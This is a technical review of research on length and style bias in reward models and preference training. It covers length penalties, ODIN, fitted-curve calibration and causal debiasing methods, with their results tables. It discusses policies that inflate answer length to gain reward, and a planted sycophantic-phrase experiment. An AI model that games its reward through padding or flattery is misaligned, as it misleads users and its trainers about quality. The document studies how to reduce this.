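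Arena's decision about search shows that the effects of style vary between tasks. Estimates from smaller projects also vary, though not always by more than chance. *RSI Arena* found a length coefficient of 0.169 in one stage of its voting and 0.394 in another, but the 95% intervals overlap (−0.036 to 0.370 and 0.242 to 0.559). In 2025, LMArena described Arena's coefficients as fairly stable over time, though people can still differ widely when the average is stable.

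Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for such differences by ranking the models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which update after every vote, and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the methods and not from the users' tastes. Some users had voted only 25 times on 20 models, far too few to rank them reliably, so even people with identical preferences would have produced quite different rankings. The PRISM ratings in the first section are better evidence that tastes differ, because people who had asked for shorter answers elsewhere gave length less weight.

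A ranking could estimate a length coefficient for each voter and shrink it toward the average, as Raj did with slopes and offsets. But about 60% of the participants in SEAL Showdown had voted three times or fewer, so most coefficients would end up close to the average.

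## Training experiments with length regularization

Arena and AlpacaEval correct for length after collecting votes on finished models. A developer who trains a policy on ratings must correct for it earlier, before the policy learns to write longer answers. Researchers have tried correcting the preference data, the reward model, the reward score and the training objective.

### How much of the gain was length

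In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much early RLHF depended on longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote better and worse answers on request.

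After training, the policies' answers were longer and earned more reward. To see how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, perhaps because Stack answers were already near the maximum length. The WebGPT estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained.

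They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, any 78-token answer earns 0.5. An AI judge compared the resulting policies with the starting model:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
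| Average tokens after standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. This can't be explained entirely by the judge favoring long answers, though it may have done so. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though the answers were longer. They suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, some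 of the extra length was useful, which is a problem for any method that treats length as pure bias.

### Balanced data and fixed penalties

Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the preference data, which resembles balanced keying in a questionnaire. They discarded pairs until the longer answer won about half the time at any given difference in length.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation with length, original | Correlation with length, balanced |
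|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Some of the lost accuracy had come only from favoring longer answers, since always choosing the longer answer is 56% to 63% accurate on these datasets. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time.

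Weakening the correlation between reward and length doesn't guarantee that the policy will write shorter answers. Another experiment added pairs that ranked a losing answer to the right question above a winning answer to a different question. This cut the correlation with length on RLCD from 0.67 to 0.43 without reducing accuracy. The policy trained on that reward still wrote 112 tokens on average, compared with 94 under standard PPO.

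The most direct method is to subtract a fixed amount for every token or character:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell$$

Singhal and colleagues scaled their version of the penalty to the spread of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty did not raise the reward. On RLCD, it shortened the answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

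A suitable value of $\alpha$ depends on the reward model. When $\alpha$ is 0.001 per character, 600 extra characters lower the reward by 0.6. This can reverse many comparisons if good and bad answers typically differ by 1 point, but hardly any if they differ by 20. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied this penalty to 33 reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The penalty left some models' preference for long answers almost intact and gave others a preference for short ones.

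### A length term in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward score to subtract a length penalty from, so *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts the penalty into the training loss.

DPO treats the policy itself as a reward model. The implicit reward of an answer is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

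so an answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely. Ordinary DPO puts the difference between two implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. Park and colleagues start from the usual RLHF objective, subtract $\alpha\ell$ from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO. The log-odds that the winning answer $w$ beats the losing answer $l$ become

$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha(\ell_w - \ell_l)$$

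This is much like the length term in Arena's style control, except that the developer chooses $\alpha$ instead of estimating it from the data.

The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign, because it makes the policy learn more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a winning answer 50 tokens longer than the losing one, the log-odds are 0.5 and the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 62%. The length term already accounts for part of the preference, so the training step is about a quarter weaker than in ordinary DPO, which starts at 50%. If the winning answer is 50 tokens shorter, the prediction is 38% and the step is about a quarter stronger.

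Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. Ordinary DPO amplified these small differences, making answers about twice as long on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that helps explain this: DPO's implicit reward is only weakly correlated with length on the training pairs, but substantially correlated with it on the trained policy's own answers, so checking the original pairs would have missed most of the problem.

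With the length term, answers stayed much closer to their original length. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers against the winning answers in the datasets. At a given $\beta$, the length term raised the win rate slightly for dialogue and lowered it slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

The gain was larger when Park and colleagues compared policies with the same average length. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 also keeps ordinary DPO's answers short, but it does so by limiting all changes to the policy. A policy with a lower $\beta$ and the length term could change more in other ways, and its win rate was nearly 20% higher for dialogue and nearly 15% higher for summaries.

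The length regularization term may be less effective when training continues for several rounds. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested it, along with a length penalty, in iterative DPO, where the policy generates new answers for further training. Both methods reduced length only to a limited extent.

### ODIN's two scores

A reward model can also learn a separate score for length, which the developer then discards. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treated length as a confounder and tried to separate it from the reward. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this within one reward model by using two output layers, or heads, that take the same internal state as input. One head produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$.

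The training loss has three parts. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum $r_Q + r_L$, so the two scores together have to predict people's choices. The second part sorts out which head handles length:

$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of answers. The expression reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The third part, $|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the weights of the two heads toward right angles, so that the heads use different aspects of the internal state. The model could minimize the last two parts by setting all the quality weights to zero, so the researchers hold the size of the weights fixed. They use only $r_Q$ to train the policy.

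They trained ODIN from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the winning answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the winning answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length with little loss of accuracy. But when people had chosen the shorter answer, ODIN still agreed with them less than half the time. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, while these accuracies imply that ODIN scores it higher about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. A likely reason this bias remains despite the low correlation is that the correlation mixes answers to different questions. If hard questions get long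 answers with low scores, the overall correlation can be zero even though the longer of two answers to the same question usually scores higher.

GPT-4 and eight college students both preferred policies trained with ODIN to policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Because AI judges may favor longer answers, the researchers compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths of roughly 220, 240 or 265 tokens. The students rated answers to 60 prompts at each length, under a guideline that listed brevity among the criteria. The two kinds of policy barely differed on general benchmarks. At 230 tokens, both scored about 49.9% on MMLU, and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the ODIN policy scored 34.6% and the other 33.9%.

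### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues correct the rewards without retraining the reward model. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

To estimate $b$ at a given length, they fit a straight line through the rewards of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. The estimate is the line's height at that length. They repeat the fit a few times with less weight on outliers, then subtract from each reward the estimate for its length. Because each line covers only nearby lengths, the overall fit can curve. Correcting 300,000 rewards takes 30 seconds on one processor.

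Suppose answers of about 500 characters average a reward of 1.0, and answers of about 2,000 characters average 1.8. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.3 for a short answer that scored 1.3 and 0.1 for a long answer that scored 1.9. The short answer now ranks first because it is further above the average for its length.

This reduced the average correlation between reward and length to 0.02 across the 33 reward models, and raised their RewardBench scores by 2.9 points on average. Part of the gain comes from the test itself. The shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench comparisons, and in 90% of those in its "Chat Hard" section, so weakening a preference for length was bound to help. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the fitted curve, which overcorrects and favors short answers.

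Results for trained policies are more informative. Huang and colleagues took five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, scored them, and used the best and worst for DPO. The table shows two starting policies, each paired with one reward model. It reports AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, length in characters, and a benchmark score that is the average of eight general tests.

| Policy | Reward used | Win rate | Length | Benchmarks |
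|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None (before DPO) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| | Original | 41.0% | 2,438 | 60.9 |
| | Length penalty | 48.4% | 1,996 | 62.1 |
| | Fitted curve subtracted | 50.5% | 1,858 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (before DPO) | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| | Original | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| | Length penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| | Fitted curve subtracted | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

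Subtracting the curve produced better policies than the original reward did, with shorter answers. The simple penalty achieved between 42% and 85% of the same improvement in win rate across the four combinations of policy and reward model. But the penalty requires a developer to find a suitable $\alpha$ for each reward model, whereas the fitted curve adjusts to the model's scale automatically.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fit a curve relating length to reward as part of training the reward model. A small neural network learns to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. The reward model then learns to predict people's choices while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two every eight steps, so the small network can detect any remaining dependence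 on length.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, flattened between 100 and 200, and showed no clear trend after that. A fixed penalty per token would therefore subtract more from a 400-token answer's reward than its length had added.

The corrected reward model became less accurate when the winning answer was longer and more accurate when it was shorter, with a slight loss overall. Zhao and colleagues then used it in two ways with Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the best of eight answers or relabeling preference pairs for DPO. Win rates are length-controlled and measured against the starting model:

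| Reward model | Best-of-8 win rate | Tokens | DPO win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 170 | 68.1% | 180 |
| ODIN | 71.6% | 123 | 68.2% | 175 |
| Bias fitting | 72.8% | 146 | 70.2% | 140 |

The reduction in length is clear, but the improvement in quality is less certain. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a win rate near 70% has a margin of error of about three points. For a smaller Qwen model, the three DPO win rates were within 0.7 points of each other. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with Huang and colleagues' local regression, which can also fit a curve, so it is hard to tell how much the extra training contributes.

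### Length as part of the request

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to make a reward model sensitive to the length the user asked for, whereas the methods described so far are meant to make it insensitive to length.

The first experiment tested how much ordinary reward models use the question. Replacing each question with the words "empty prompt" changed the accuracy of a Qwen2-1.5B reward model from 63.9% to 64.1%, and replacing it with a randomly chosen question gave 64.4%. Across six models, the preferred answer stayed the same in more than 85% of pairs. Length could explain much of this, since the winning answer was longer in 60% of the pairs and rewards rose steadily with length. However, a well-written answer may also look better than a careless one whatever the question.

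These reward models were also no better than chance at identifying which of two suitable answers obeyed a stated word limit. Training them directly on examples with word limits quickly fixed this, but made them worse at scoring content.

Response-conditioned modeling therefore keeps the answer the same and changes the question. ("Response" here means the language model's answer.) Suppose the winning answer to a question has 150 words and the losing one has 80. The method creates two comparisons:

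- The 150-word answer should score higher for the original question than for the same question with "in 100 words or less" added.
- The 80-word answer should score higher for the question with "in 120 words or less" added than for the original question.

The answer is identical on both sides of each comparison, so a general preference for length can't predict the result. The reward model has to relate the answer's length to the instruction. The first comparison raises the winning answer's score for the original question, and the second lowers the losing answer's score, so the original preference still affects training even though the two answers are never compared directly.

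The second comparison is somewhat artificial, because adding a limit that an answer already meets doesn't make the answer better. To test judgment of content, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, making the winning answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. Most ordinary reward models scored no more than 60% on this balanced test. In their ICLR 2026 paper, Cai and colleagues report that their method improved both judgment of content and adherence to length instructions, and that it also worked with DPO.

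### When longer answers really are better

Huang and colleagues' correction assumes that answers of different lengths have equal true rewards on average. ODIN and bias fitting make a similar assumption when they push the correlation between reward and length to zero. If longer answers tend to be better, these methods, like Arena's style control, remove some of the reward for quality along with the bias.

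Suppose short answers have an average quality of 1 and long answers an average quality of 3. The reward model measures quality correctly but adds an undeserved 1 to every long answer, so the average rewards are 1 and 4. Now compare a fairly good short answer with an average long one:

| | Quality | Reward | After subtracting the average for its length | After subtracting only the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
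| Short answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Long answer | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The original reward ranked the two answers correctly. The full correction reverses the ranking because it removes 3 points from the gap between long and short answers, when only 1 point was bias. A policy trained on the corrected reward would learn to give the short answer, which is half as good.

Researchers who propose these corrections recognize the problem. Zhao and colleagues note that people may have good reasons to prefer detailed answers and that users sometimes ask for them. Fein and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and worsen the resulting policies.

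One reply is to subtract only part of the curve, which Huang and colleagues do by first multiplying it by a constant $\gamma$. In the example above, $\gamma = 1/3$ removes exactly the bias. In their experiment with Llama-3-8B, the win rate was 41.0% with $\gamma = 0$, 46.4% with $\gamma = 0.4$, and 50.5% with $\gamma = 1$. But choosing the right $\gamma$ requires outside evidence of quality, and RewardBench favors short answers, so a value based on it is probably too high for general use.

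Some evidence also suggests that full corrections do little harm in practice. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on the original reward lowered the average benchmark score, and correcting for length recovered some of the loss. This makes it unlikely that the correction greatly reduces general ability. However, several of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which would not show whether a policy had stopped giving useful explanations.

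Another reply is to let the correction depend on the question. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2025 method called ALBM, by Bu and colleagues, in which a prompt analyzer adjusts the reward to suit each prompt. A simple version of this idea would keep ODIN's length score instead of discarding it:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

The weight $w(x)$ would be near 0 for "What is the capital of Peru?" and higher for "Explain in detail how a mortgage works". Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.3 and a length score of 0.2, while a long answer has 1.0 for both. The short answer wins by 0.3 if the weight is 0, but the long answer wins, 1.80 to 1.46, if the weight is 0.8.

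The right weights are then hard to find. If a developer estimates them from ordinary preference ratings, and people overrate long explanations of mortgages, the weight for such questions will be too high. Explicit requests for detail or brevity are better evidence, and response-conditioned modeling has the advantage of using them, but most questions don't include one.

Corrections from 2023 and 2024 also assume that the reward model overvalues length, but some newer reward models penalize padding in math solutions too heavily. A fixed penalty per token would make that worse. A fitted curve can in principle correct a bias in either direction, but these newer models give longer answers higher rewards across varied questions, so a curve fitted to all those questions would rise with length. Subtracting it would penalize the padded math solutions even more.

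## Causal debiasing of reward models

The length corrections in the previous section subtract whatever correlates with length, including credit for useful content when longer answers are better. Causal methods aim to remove only the change in reward that would result from changing an answer's presentation but not its substance. Researchers have tried adding training pairs, adding a penalty to the training loss, editing finished reward models, and reweighting the training data.

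### What the data would have to contain

A small diagram helps to state the problem. Each arrow means that one thing influences another:

- question → substance, and question → surface features
- substance → surface features, and surface features → substance
- substance → rating
- surface features → rating

A request for a proof calls for more content and more words. Extra content takes up space, and a word limit forces content out. A correlation between length and rating therefore mixes the direct effect of length with effects that run through the question and the substance. If the target is correctness, debiasing means deleting the direct arrow from length to rating in the causal diagram. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) draw a similar diagram for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*.

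Suppose half of all answers are complete, and 80% of the complete answers are long but only 20% of the incomplete ones are. Raters add 2 points for completeness and 0.5 for length. Long answers then average 2.1 points and short ones 0.4, so the gap of 1.7 is more than three times the true effect of length.

*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) gives two standard assumptions under which a researcher could recover the 0.5. Ignorability requires that answers with the same recorded characteristics not differ in length for any reason that also affects their ratings. If the data recorded completeness, comparing complete answers with each other would give the right effect. Overlap requires that each group of answers with the same recorded characteristics contain both long and short answers. If every complete answer were long and every incomplete one short, the researcher could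 not separate the effect of length from that of completeness.

Preference data usually meet neither condition. They record the text and the choice but not the substance. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) adds that a user's expertise can influence both the answers they see and the ones they prefer, and the data rarely record expertise either. Overlap fails because some combinations of substance and style hardly exist, such as a full derivation in ten words. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) warns that estimates of a treatment's effect become unreliable when the other characteristics nearly determine the treatment.

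A trained reward model is easier to study than a human rater because it can score any text, including both versions of the same answer. The second version is hard to write, so RATE rewrites each text twice.

### Adding pairs to the training data

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal methods into those that weaken the influence of spurious features and those that strengthen the influence of the features that ought to matter. RRM, by Liu and colleagues, belongs to the first group. It augments the training data by reusing answers to other questions, so no answers need to be rewritten. An off-topic answer keeps its length and bullet points but loses its relevance. RRM therefore adds pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one, and pairs of off-topic answers labeled as ties.

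For a tie, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points, so training pulls them together.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine such ties with pairs that strengthen quality attributes. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

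1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The better version wins each new pair.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, appear again under an unrelated question, labeled as ties.
4. The researchers keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

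The ties are meant to correct for side effects of the rewriting. Suppose a clearer version of an answer is also longer. Under the original question, the label trains the reward model to favor both clarity and length. Under an unrelated question, neither version is useful, so the tie trains the model not to reward the extra length. This works if the model treats length the same way in relevant and irrelevant answers. But the model could also fit both labels by rewarding length only in relevant answers, which are the ones that matter in practice.

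Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. These are the accuracies for Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B:

| Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

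Crome's lead over RRM comes from the safety questions. Without them, its average would be about a point lower than RRM's. It also scores lower than RRM on Chat Hard, where the better answer is usually the shorter one. In a version that takes both answers as input, Crome beats RRM in all four categories, by 1.3 points on Chat Hard and 12.4 on safety.

reWordBench is a more direct test. It applies 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The version of Crome that reads both answers was more accurate than RRM on 21 of them, but it was also more accurate before the changes. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to its RewardBench score, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so its advantage comes mostly from better accuracy in general and only slightly from greater robustness.

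Kim and colleagues focus on length and vary it separately from content. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer won and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers in two ways. Content-fixed rewrites add or remove filler and repetition. Length-fixed rewrites change the content, such as by replacing a fact or removing a detail, but keep the length about the same. A classifier then checked whether the content had stayed the same or changed as intended.

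The next step is to find pairs in which length determined a reward model's preference. Suppose the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If it prefers B after A is cut to B's length with its content unchanged, its preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased when more than half of its content-fixed comparisons flipped, which happened in 47% of pairs. They retrained on the flipped comparisons and on length-fixed pairs, in which the original answer beats a version of the same length with worse content.

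A flip shows that the rewrite mattered, but not that B is the better answer, because GPT-4o-mini may have made A worse while shortening it. The new label also comes from the reward model, since Kim and colleagues discarded the original preference labels before this step.

The first four columns below show accuracy on RewardBench. The last shows accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes in which people chose a clearly shorter answer.

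| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8% | 48.5% | 33.4% | 42.0% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.9% | 48.7% | 51.4% | 48.5% | 46.3% |
| Retrained on counterfactual pairs | 49.1% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 49.5% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining reduced length bias without harming general performance, but the table suggests a less favorable reading. Random guessing would score 50% in every column, and the retrained model is always within three points of that. Replacing a strong preference for length with random scores would produce the same improvement in the last column.

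The policies are better evidence for the method. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, a policy trained on the new reward had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained on the original reward. Its answers were about half as long, and its raw win rate was also higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%. Random rewards would be unlikely to produce these results, so the retrained reward model probably learned something useful that RewardBench doesn't measure.

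### Making the reward independent of a feature

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoid rewriting answers because they consider it very hard to turn a 100-word answer into its exact 50-word counterpart. A reward is counterfactually invariant to a feature if it would stay the same whatever value the feature took. They argue that a reward invariant to length should have the same distribution for short and long answers, which they can check without rewrites.

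They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between two bins in the average of any function of the reward from a chosen family. It can detect differences that a correlation misses. If half the short answers score 0 and half score 2, while every long answer scores 1, the correlation between reward and length is zero but the distributions differ.

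Wang, Zhao and colleagues say that matching distributions is necessary for invariance, but acknowledge that matching does not guarantee invariance. It is not even necessary if long answers are better on average, and ODIN has the same problem. A conditional version of the method partly allows for this by matching distributions separately for winning and losing answers.

The largest effect came from a planted bias. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the winning answer in 80% of training pairs and the losing answer in the rest. They then trained policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but in their prompt template the user's suggested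 answer is correct. The result shows that the method can reduce the use of a stock phrase, but it is little evidence of whether the method reduces agreement with users who are wrong.

For length, policies trained with the penalty had higher win rates than those trained with a simple length penalty. Another test involved classifying film reviews after training on data that linked a topic, such as comedy, with positive reviews. The conditional version of the penalty reduced this bias more than the unconditional version, but it lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 73.9% to 57.6%, while the unconditional version raised it to 88.0%. On restaurant reviews, both versions greatly improved accuracy.

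### Projecting out a direction

Retraining is expensive, so Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model instead. Just before the final score, the model represents each answer as a list of numbers $h$, which can be pictured as a point in space. The researchers average $h$ over verbose correct math solutions and over concise ones. The direction from the second average to the first, scaled to length 1, is the bias direction $p$. They then remove each answer's component along it:

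$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the component disappears completely.

In two dimensions, suppose verbose solutions average $(3.2, 2.6)$ and concise ones $(2.0, 1.0)$. The difference is $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2, so $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the reward be $w\cdot h$ with $w = (1, 0.5)$. A concise correct answer and a verbose incorrect one then score as follows:

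| | $h$ | Reward | $p\cdot h$ | $h_{\text{null}}$ | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.0 | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.5 |
| Verbose, incorrect | (2, 2) | 3.0 | 2.8 | (0.32, −0.24) | 0.2 |

The projection puts the correct answer ahead. At half strength, the rewards would be 1.5 and 1.6, and the incorrect answer would still win.

The method can also remove substance, as the same example shows. Suppose getting the facts right moves an answer one unit in the direction $(1, 0)$, which raises the original reward by 1. After the projection, the same improvement raises the reward by only 0.4, because part of it lay along $p$. If correctness pointed exactly along $p$, the projection would remove its entire effect on the reward.

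Fein and colleagues report that the projection narrowed the gap between concise and verbose correct solutions without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, it cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, the old model that favored long answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalized padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. A projection can therefore correct a bias in either direction, which a fixed length penalty cannot do.

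They also built a direction from hedged and unhedged answers. After they removed it, every reward model scored the direct wording higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged wording higher when it had not. But the strength of the edit matters. Removing the direction for stated confidence at a strength of 1.5 reduced the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's favored confidence label and its correctness to 0.01.

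Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length projection and did not change after the hedging projection. Fein and colleagues call these results non-inferior to the original, using a 5-point margin. That margin is generous, since it's about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, but the measured losses are much smaller.

### Fixing neurons at their medians

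Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons in a reward model. Their method, CIRM, targets bias from length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the question. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with it across 500 RewardBench examples. When the model scores a new answer, they hold these neurons at their median values.

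The neurons are causal mediators, meaning they lie on the path from the answer to the reward. Holding them constant leaves the controlled direct effect, which is the answer's influence on the reward through other paths. This removes only style if the chosen neurons carry only style, but a neuron that tracks length may also track how many steps a solution contains.

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a length penalty and with Huang and colleagues' fitted curve. The columns show accuracy on RM-Bench, where style favors the right answer in the easy comparisons and the wrong answer in the hard ones.

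| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Fitted curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

The fitted curve overcorrected FsfairX so much that the easy comparisons became the difficult ones. CIRM avoids that trade-off mainly by changing very little. Its automatic search selected about 21,000 neurons in GRM but only 1,900 in FsfairX, less than 0.1% of the total. That small number may explain why FsfairX did not improve on the hard comparisons.

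The effects on policies were larger. Training Llama-3-8B on GRM's preferences with CIRM raised its length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% and its raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate more, to 44.5%, but lowered the raw rate to 40.2%. CIRM did not shorten the answers, so the improvement did not come from brevity.

### Choosing a correction for each dataset

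A reward model may overvalue length in one collection of answers and confidence in another. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, therefore prepare a separate correction for each of several features and choose among them for each new dataset. They change only the weights $w$ that turn $h$ into a reward:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is equivalent to the projection above. In the two-dimensional example, changing $w$ from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0.4, -0.3)$ gives the same new rewards, 0.5 and 0.2.

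The main difference is how BiasReducer finds the direction $C$. An encoder learns to detect each feature from ordinary answer pairs and controlled rewrites, and $C$ is the direction in which $h$ varies with the detected feature. A decoder is trained alongside the encoder to reconstruct the difference in $h$ between two answers, and it also has a direction for each feature. Using the decoder's direction instead raised accuracy by only about half a point, compared with 6 to 16 points for $C$, so a direction that is good for reconstruction isn't necessarily good for correcting the reward.

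For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. It doesn't need to know which answers people preferred. These are average accuracies over five reward models:

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned with RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
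| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

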